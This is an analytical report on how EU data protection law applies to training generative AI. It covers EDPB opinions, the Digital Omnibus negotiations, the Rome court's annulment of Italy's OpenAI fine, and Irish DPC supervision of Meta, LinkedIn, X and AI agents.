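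Each of these answers is reasonable, but together they mean that a company can have a lighter duty to inform people if it scrapes data about more people. The EDPB offsets this a little, because it treats a larger scrape as a greater interference with people's rights, which counts against the company in the balancing test. It also warns companies not to rely on the exemption routinely unless they are processing data for archiving, research or statistics. But most large web scrapes for AI resemble the 20-year collection, so routine use of the exemption seems hard to avoid.

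A company that scrapes personal data has to rely mainly on a public notice to inform people. The notice must identify the sources as precisely as possible and describe the crawler. If a full list of sources is impracticable, the company must list as many as it can, describe the types it left out and explain why. The Board also recommends a searchable list of scraped domains and web addresses with the dates of collection. People who know of the company could then check whether it had scraped, for example, their blog.

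### Health, politics and other special categories

Article 9 prohibits processing special categories of data, such as data on health or political opinions, and legitimate interest is not one of its exceptions. A company that passes the balancing test therefore still needs an Article 9 exception to process such data.

The Board did not analyse this problem in Opinion 28/2024. It only restated the prohibition and quoted *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*. In that case, the Court held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, the prohibition covers the whole set if even one sensitive item falls under no exception. For example, a scrape of ten million forum posts might include one in which a woman describes her brother's depression. He did not make that public himself, so the exception for data that people have manifestly made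 public does not apply, and the judgment, read literally, makes the whole scrape unlawful.

In the draft guidelines, the Board cites *GC and Others* (2019), a judgment on search engines. The Court held that Article 9's prohibition on processing sensitive data applies to search engines, but only within their "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". A search engine must check a link that appears in the results for a person's name when that person asks it to, but it does not have to check every page for sensitive data before indexing it.

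The Board thinks this reasoning can also apply to sensitive data that a developer collects by accident, if four conditions hold:

- The processing has relevant similarities with a search engine's.
- The developer does not intend to process sensitive data, and only a residue gets through despite its precautions.
- It is difficult or impossible to tell how much sensitive data the scrape contains, and therefore to prevent its collection.
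- The developer takes measures within its powers to stop the data from spreading.

Under those measures, the developer must filter data before collecting it, delete sensitive data as soon as it finds any, test the model's resistance to data extraction and monitor its output after release. It must also delete data on request if the request plausibly indicates that the data is sensitive.

The comparison with search engines works fairly well for a finished chatbot, because typing a person's name into one is a lot like typing it into Google, and the company can respond to a complaint by blocking the answer. It works much less well for training. A search engine that removes a link has largely undone its own contribution to the harm. A developer that deletes the post about the brother's depression still has a model trained on it, and the Board concedes elsewhere in the draft that personal data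 "cannot be easily deleted from a model". A search engine also needs to cover most of the web to be useful, while a developer can leave out whole categories of websites and still build a working language model.

The Board does not explain which similarities with a search engine are relevant, although the rest of its reasoning depends on that condition. Its section on special categories also does not address *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, a more recent and stricter judgment. A court could perhaps reconcile the two judgments, because Meta was linking data about people's visits to other websites to their user accounts, which is more deliberate than collecting a forum post incidentally. But until the Court of Justice rules on AI training, developers who scrape the open web are relying on an analogy in a draft.

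### Objections from developers and privacy advocates

Developers complain that case-by-case tests give them little certainty. A company must decide whether it may use a dataset before paying for training, and an authority may disagree years later. Adopting the safeguards on the Board's list does not guarantee that a company will pass the test, since the Board calls the list "non-exhaustive and non-prescriptive".

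The EDPB replies that only national authorities can investigate particular models, and that the technology changes too quickly for a complete set of rules. These are good reasons not to approve specific products in advance, but they do not explain why the Opinion has so few worked examples of the balancing test. The examples in the draft are an improvement.

Privacy advocates argue that a right to object is of little use once training is over. The company can remove someone's data from the dataset for its next model, but the existing model keeps whatever it learned. The Board largely agrees, and proposes that companies let people opt out before training, with a waiting period in which to do so. It also suggests that companies keep a list of people who do not want their data collected from certain websites.

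This answer is weaker than the objection. The early opt-out is one of several measures a company may choose, and it helps only people who hear about it in time. To join an opt-out list, they must also tell the company which accounts are theirs, which is unattractive to anyone who posts under a pseudonym. If late objections are as ineffective as the Board suggests, there is a good case for making the early opt-out a standard condition of large-scale scraping.

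### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may soon change the law on AI training. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. It would add an Article 88c to the GDPR, expressly allowing companies to train AI models on personal data on the basis of legitimate interest. The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not necessarily be personal for one organisation just because another could identify the person.

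In a joint opinion in February 2026, the Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor supported the article on AI training if lawmakers added safeguards (Agence Europe, 2026), but opposed the proposed new definition of personal data. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White) quotes the Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who said the definition "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data" and pointed to the Court of Justice's position. The Court's position in *EDPS v SRB* already allows the same data to be personal for one holder and anonymous for another.

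National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, dropped the new definition early on, a change that EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed. Their draft of 15 April also rejected Article 88c, on AI training. But by 21 May a new draft again allowed AI development and deployment to rely on legitimate interest, according to *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says* (Tar and Newman, 2026).

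The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. The position keeps the existing definition of personal data and includes an article allowing companies to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest. According to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), people would keep a right to object. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, though the German objections that Rudl describes mainly concern cookies.

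noyb says the Council's position creates "massive loopholes for AI", and Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reports that campaigners call the AI clause a blanket permission. That may overstate it. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, points out that developers already rely on legitimate interest, and that the article would settle a legal dispute over whether they may. Since it refers to the existing legal basis in Article 6(1)(f), companies would presumably still have to show necessity and pass the balancing test.

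The larger change may be to the rules on special categories of personal data. White reports that the Council's text would allow developers to train AI on this sensitive data, subject to new safeguards. That could give them a much firmer basis than a comparison with search engines.

Other critics want more deregulation. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) objected in June that the governments had moved much of the reform from the binding articles into explanatory passages and Board guidance, while expanding the Board's mandate. The October position still gives the Board a role in advising on how to pseudonymise and anonymise data.

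The bill is not yet law. The European Parliament must adopt its position before it can negotiate a final text with the Council and the Commission. In October, observers expected it to adopt that position in February 2027. That date is now in doubt because, as the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus* reported in December 2026, the Parliament paused its talks over a split within the European People's Party, the Parliament's largest group. noyb's *Ranking* analysed more than 1,000 proposed amendments on data protection and cookies.

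## What have national authorities done about generative AI companies, and has coordination worked?

Italy fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT in 2024, and a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026 without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law. The court held that the case belonged to Ireland's data protection authority, which mostly negotiates changes to AI products before they launch.

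### Italy's case against OpenAI

On 20 March 2023, a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other users' conversations. Ten days later Italy's authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. In its emergency order, the Garante cited the bug and concerns about OpenAI's legal basis, privacy information and lack of age checks. OpenAI then suspended access to ChatGPT from Italy.

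On 11 April the Garante lifted the ban subject to conditions, including an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), OpenAI introduced a privacy notice, an opt-out from training and an age check within weeks.

The Garante went on investigating and notified OpenAI of formal charges in January 2024. It adopted its decision on 2 November and, as Chiara (2025), in *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance*, records, announced it on 20 December, three days after the Board adopted its Opinion on AI models. The later judgment of the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) lists the Garante's findings:

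- OpenAI had not notified the Garante of the March 2023 data breach.
- It had not shown that it identified a legal basis for training its models before it started.
- Its privacy policy did not give people the information the GDPR requires.
- It had no system for checking users' ages.
- It had not run the information campaign that the Garante ordered in April 2023.

Besides the fine, OpenAI had to run a six-month campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet, with content approved by the Garante.

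The finding on training concerns only what OpenAI could prove about its preparations. A company could fail on that point even if legitimate interest would have justified the training, so the fine would probably not have settled whether developers may scrape the web, even if it had been upheld.

OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds. On 21 March 2025 the court suspended the fine, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full €15 million. The appeal had already suspended the campaign automatically. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the whole decision on the first ground, that the Garante had no competence to make it, and did not examine the other nine. OpenAI's law firm, WSGR, announced a "landmark" win without mentioning that the court had decided the case on competence alone.

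### Why the court sent the case to Ireland

OpenAI registered an Irish company on 24 March 2023, four days after the bug. But Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) did not recognise it as OpenAI's EU establishment until 15 February 2024, about three weeks after the Garante had brought its charges. From then on, the DPC was the lead authority under the one-stop-shop.

The GDPR does not say what happens to a case already open when a company acquires a lead authority. The Board addressed this in Opinion 8/2019, which France and Sweden requested. If a company creates its main establishment in an EU country during a case, the case passes to that country's authority, which continues it in cooperation with the others. The transfer can happen at any time before an authority adopts a final decision.

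The Garante argued that the rule applied only to continuing infringements. It had sent Ireland the files on those and kept the infringements it considered complete before 15 February 2024. For example, a company has 72 hours to report a data breach, and OpenAI had missed that deadline long before it had a recognised Irish office. The Garante relied on paragraph 16 of the Opinion, where the Board wrote that the questions it was answering "mainly" concerned continuing infringements.

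The judge, Damiana Colla, replied that "mainly" does not mean "only". If competence depended on whether an infringement was over, a court would have to examine the substance of the case to determine who could decide it. Several authorities could also end up handling parts of the same case. She noted that other authorities with open investigations into OpenAI had handed their files to Ireland.

The practical argument is good, since the date of a final decision is much easier to establish than the date when an infringement ended. The reading of paragraph 16 is less convincing. That paragraph explains that a company's establishment can change during an infringement only if the infringement lasts for some time. The judge took this as a remark about which cases are most common, but the Board may have been describing the cases it had in mind.

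The ChatGPT taskforce also seems to have been closer to the Garante's view. The Cross-Border Data Forum quotes a footnote in the taskforce's 2024 report, under which pending proceedings should go to the lead authority if the infringement is of a "continuing or continuous nature". Neither that report nor the Board's 2019 opinion stated plainly what should happen to completed infringements. The Garante sits on the Board, yet in the court's view it misjudged what the opinion required. Clearer wording in either text might have saved it months of work on a decision it had no power to make.

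### Can anyone still rule on ChatGPT's launch?

The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), expects the allegations to survive and presumably pass to the Irish DPC. Christakis and Monga, in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), doubt that the DPC can take them over. An authority can act as lead only if the company is established in its country, and OpenAI had no recognised establishment in Ireland when it launched ChatGPT. If the Italian Garante is excluded and the DPC has no power over that period either, no authority can punish what happened then.

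They warn that other companies could use the same route. About a dozen European authorities are investigating the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, which has no EU establishment. If DeepSeek opened a recognised office a month before one of them issued a fine, all of them would have to give up their cases under the court's reasoning.

This outcome isn't inevitable. Opinion 8/2019 says the case continues before the new lead authority, which suggests the DPC inherits all of it, including the parts about completed infringements. But the Rome court did not rule on the DPC's powers, and Christakis and Monga think the question may need to go to the Court of Justice. Even if the DPC does inherit such cases, a company can still choose its regulator after a case against it has begun.

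A single judge issued the judgment at first instance. In June 2026 PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reported that the Garante could still appeal to Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation. Public accounts do not mention an appeal, so it is unclear whether the judgment is final.

There is no public sign that the Data Protection Commission (DPC) has taken up the Italian allegations. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists three new inquiries announced that year, into a children's hospital, TikTok and X, but none into OpenAI.

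The report describes a review of ChatGPT Agent, a feature that can compare flight prices or book a restaurant table. OpenAI told the DPC about it in February 2025. The DPC read the company's risk assessment, asked for a technical demonstration and recommended clearer information for users. OpenAI then rewrote part of a help page, linked to it from the introductory screens and added a warning that users should monitor the agent. It launched the feature in the EU that July. The changes were modest and did not concern how OpenAI trained its models in 2022.

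### How Ireland supervises AI companies

*Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, which the Data Protection Commission (DPC) published in September 2026, describes the commission's supervision as voluntary and separate from formal inquiries. Companies bring their plans to the DPC, which tries to identify serious risks before a product reaches the European market.

Ahead of that report, Deputy Commissioner Cathal Ryan said in a speech that the DPC had dealt with companies about roughly 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025, according to Linkomies in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*. He said AI now accounted for 25% of its dealings with companies, and generative AI for 79% of that share, or about a fifth of the total. Formal inquiries are far rarer than supervision. Maples Group's *Spotlight on the Irish Data Protection Commission's Annual Report*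 lists 1,222 supervision engagements on all subjects in 2025 and 87 statutory inquiries open at the end of the year.

Meta is the best-documented case. In June 2024, at the request of Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), it agreed to pause its plan to train language models on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram in the EU. During the pause, the DPC asked the Board for an opinion, which became Opinion 28/2024. Meta submitted revised documents in February 2025. After further talks, it notified all users, gave them longer notice and made its objection form easier to use. It also added measures to remove identifying details and to filter the training data and the model's output.

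Meta began training in May 2025. The DPC says it "has not approved or found compliant" Meta's use of the data, and it required Meta to report on the safeguards after a training run.

A German consumer organisation, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, tried to stop Meta's AI training in court. On 23 May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused an urgent injunction, finding after a preliminary examination that Meta could rely on legitimate interest. The court held that Article 9's prohibition on processing sensitive data would apply to third parties' data only once the person concerned asked Meta to remove it. This reasoning resembles the comparison with search engines that the Board adopted in its draft guidelines a year later. Hamburg's authority had been considering its own urgent order against Meta but dropped the idea after the ruling.

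Coordination worked fairly well in Meta's case. The lead authority stopped the plan, the Board gave a common answer to the legal questions, and the other authorities did not issue separate orders. It is less clear whether people were well protected, because someone who appears in a friend's public photo caption may never have received Meta's notice, and nobody has issued a final decision on whether the training was lawful.

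LinkedIn went through a similar process before it started training on its members' data in November 2025. After the DPC objected to parts of the plan, LinkedIn reduced the amount of data and the period it covered, strengthened its measures to exclude members under 18, and added filters for pages likely to contain sensitive information, such as trade union content. The DPC again said it had not approved the training and asked for a report within five months.

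### Two inquiries into Grok

The DPC took a harder line with X, the social network whose public posts helped train the chatbot Grok. In August 2024 it urgently asked the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' posts. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, the case ended in September when X agreed to suspend the processing permanently, and the DPC was the first lead authority to use such powers over AI.

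The dispute over training continued after that agreement. In April 2025 the DPC opened a formal inquiry into the use of public posts to develop Grok, covering whether the use was lawful and transparent and whether X could reuse the posts for a new purpose. The DPC was still gathering information at the end of the year.

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) opened a second inquiry in February 2026, after media reports that people could prompt Grok to generate sexualised images of real people, including children. It is examining, among other things, whether X assessed the risks in advance and built data protection into the design, as the GDPR requires. If X brought the image feature to the DPC before launch, the DPC should have caught this kind of danger. If it did not, the case shows the weakness of a voluntary system, since a company can choose not to take part.

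### AI agents and private messages

An AI agent connected to someone's email can read messages from people who have never heard of the agent. On 4 December 2026, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) disclosed in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026) that several companies had planned to train their models on data that agents and similar tools extracted from private messages. The companies committed not to do this after talks with the DPC.

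The DPC called such training "a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users" and said that it does not comply with the GDPR. This is much firmer than its position on public posts, where it let Meta and LinkedIn go ahead but did not approve their practices. The difference makes sense because a woman who emails her brother about a cancer diagnosis has no reason to expect that his AI assistant will pass her words to a developer, and she can't opt out of a service she doesn't use.

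The commitments on sensitive data are less complete. Several companies have promised not to train on special categories of data, such as health records that an agent accesses through a connected app, but the DPC is still negotiating this and other issues. The DPC did not name the companies or publish their commitments, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell if a company breaks them.

### DeepSeek, Replika and a wider taskforce

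In January 2025 the Garante restricted the processing of Italian users' data by the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek, whose app had gained millions of downloads within days (Garante, 2026). The restriction was still in force in March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum, which attributes it to DeepSeek's failure to engage with the GDPR's requirements.

In February 2025, shortly after the Italian order, the Board extended the ChatGPT taskforce's remit to AI enforcement in general and decided to set up a quick response team for urgent cases. These changes made sense because DeepSeek, like ChatGPT two years earlier, had no lead authority. But the taskforce still cannot make binding decisions. Christakis and Monga count a dozen parallel investigations, which suggests that the authorities have done more to share information than to divide the work.

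The Garante acted against Replika, a chatbot that people use as a virtual friend or partner, before it acted against ChatGPT. In February 2023 it ordered Replika's American developer, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of the risks to children. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million, finding that the company had not identified a legal basis for its processing, had an inadequate privacy policy and lacked effective age checks. It had found much the same failings at OpenAI.

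### One fine and no survivors?

"One Fine, Zero Survivors", published by the Cross-Border Data Forum the day after the Rome judgment, describes the Italian decision as the only final one about the period when generative AI was launched to the public. The title is wrong about generative AI as a whole, because Replika was also fined, but the claim in the text appears to be correct for ChatGPT's launch. Spain, Poland, France and several German authorities had all opened investigations. Shortly after the Italian fine, an official from one country told the author that its own OpenAI decision was ready, but it never appeared.

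Critics also point to Ireland's overall record on fines. PPC Land (2026) cites a claim by noyb that Ireland had collected only 0.6% of the fines it had imposed on large companies. This is weaker evidence of leniency than it looks, because the state receives the money only after a court confirms the fine, and companies often appeal. TikTok, for example, is contesting a €530 million fine from 2025 over data transfers to China. The low collection rate helps explain why a regulator might prefer an agreement that takes effect immediately.

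Italy's experience supports that preference to some extent. OpenAI changed ChatGPT within weeks of the 2023 emergency order, while the decision to fine the company came 19 months after the order and was later overturned in court. But the order worked because OpenAI had lost access to a whole country. Negotiation without such a threat may achieve much less, and companies may take the DPC seriously partly because it has fined others heavily and taken X to court.

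Unlike private talks, fines and formal decisions also show other companies what the law requires, and they give the company involved or a complainant something to challenge in court. When the DPC lets training go ahead but declines to call it lawful, small developers learn very little about what they may do.

The promise on private messages is the best evidence so far that supervision works, because the companies had a specific plan and dropped it. Meta's year-long pause is also good evidence, but the changes to ChatGPT Agent are much weaker. In all these cases, though, the public has to rely largely on the DPC's own account of what it achieved.

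Better evidence would start with a comparison of what each company first proposed and what it launched. Researchers could also compare the European version of a product with the version offered elsewhere, since a protection that appears everywhere may have nothing to do with the DPC. They could test whether the safeguards work, for instance by checking if a model reproduces posts from people who had objected. The DPC should already have some of this material. LinkedIn's report on its safeguards was due by about April 2026, and Meta was due to submit one after its first training run on European data. Publishing these reports, with trade secrets removed, would let outsiders judge how much the negotiations achieved.
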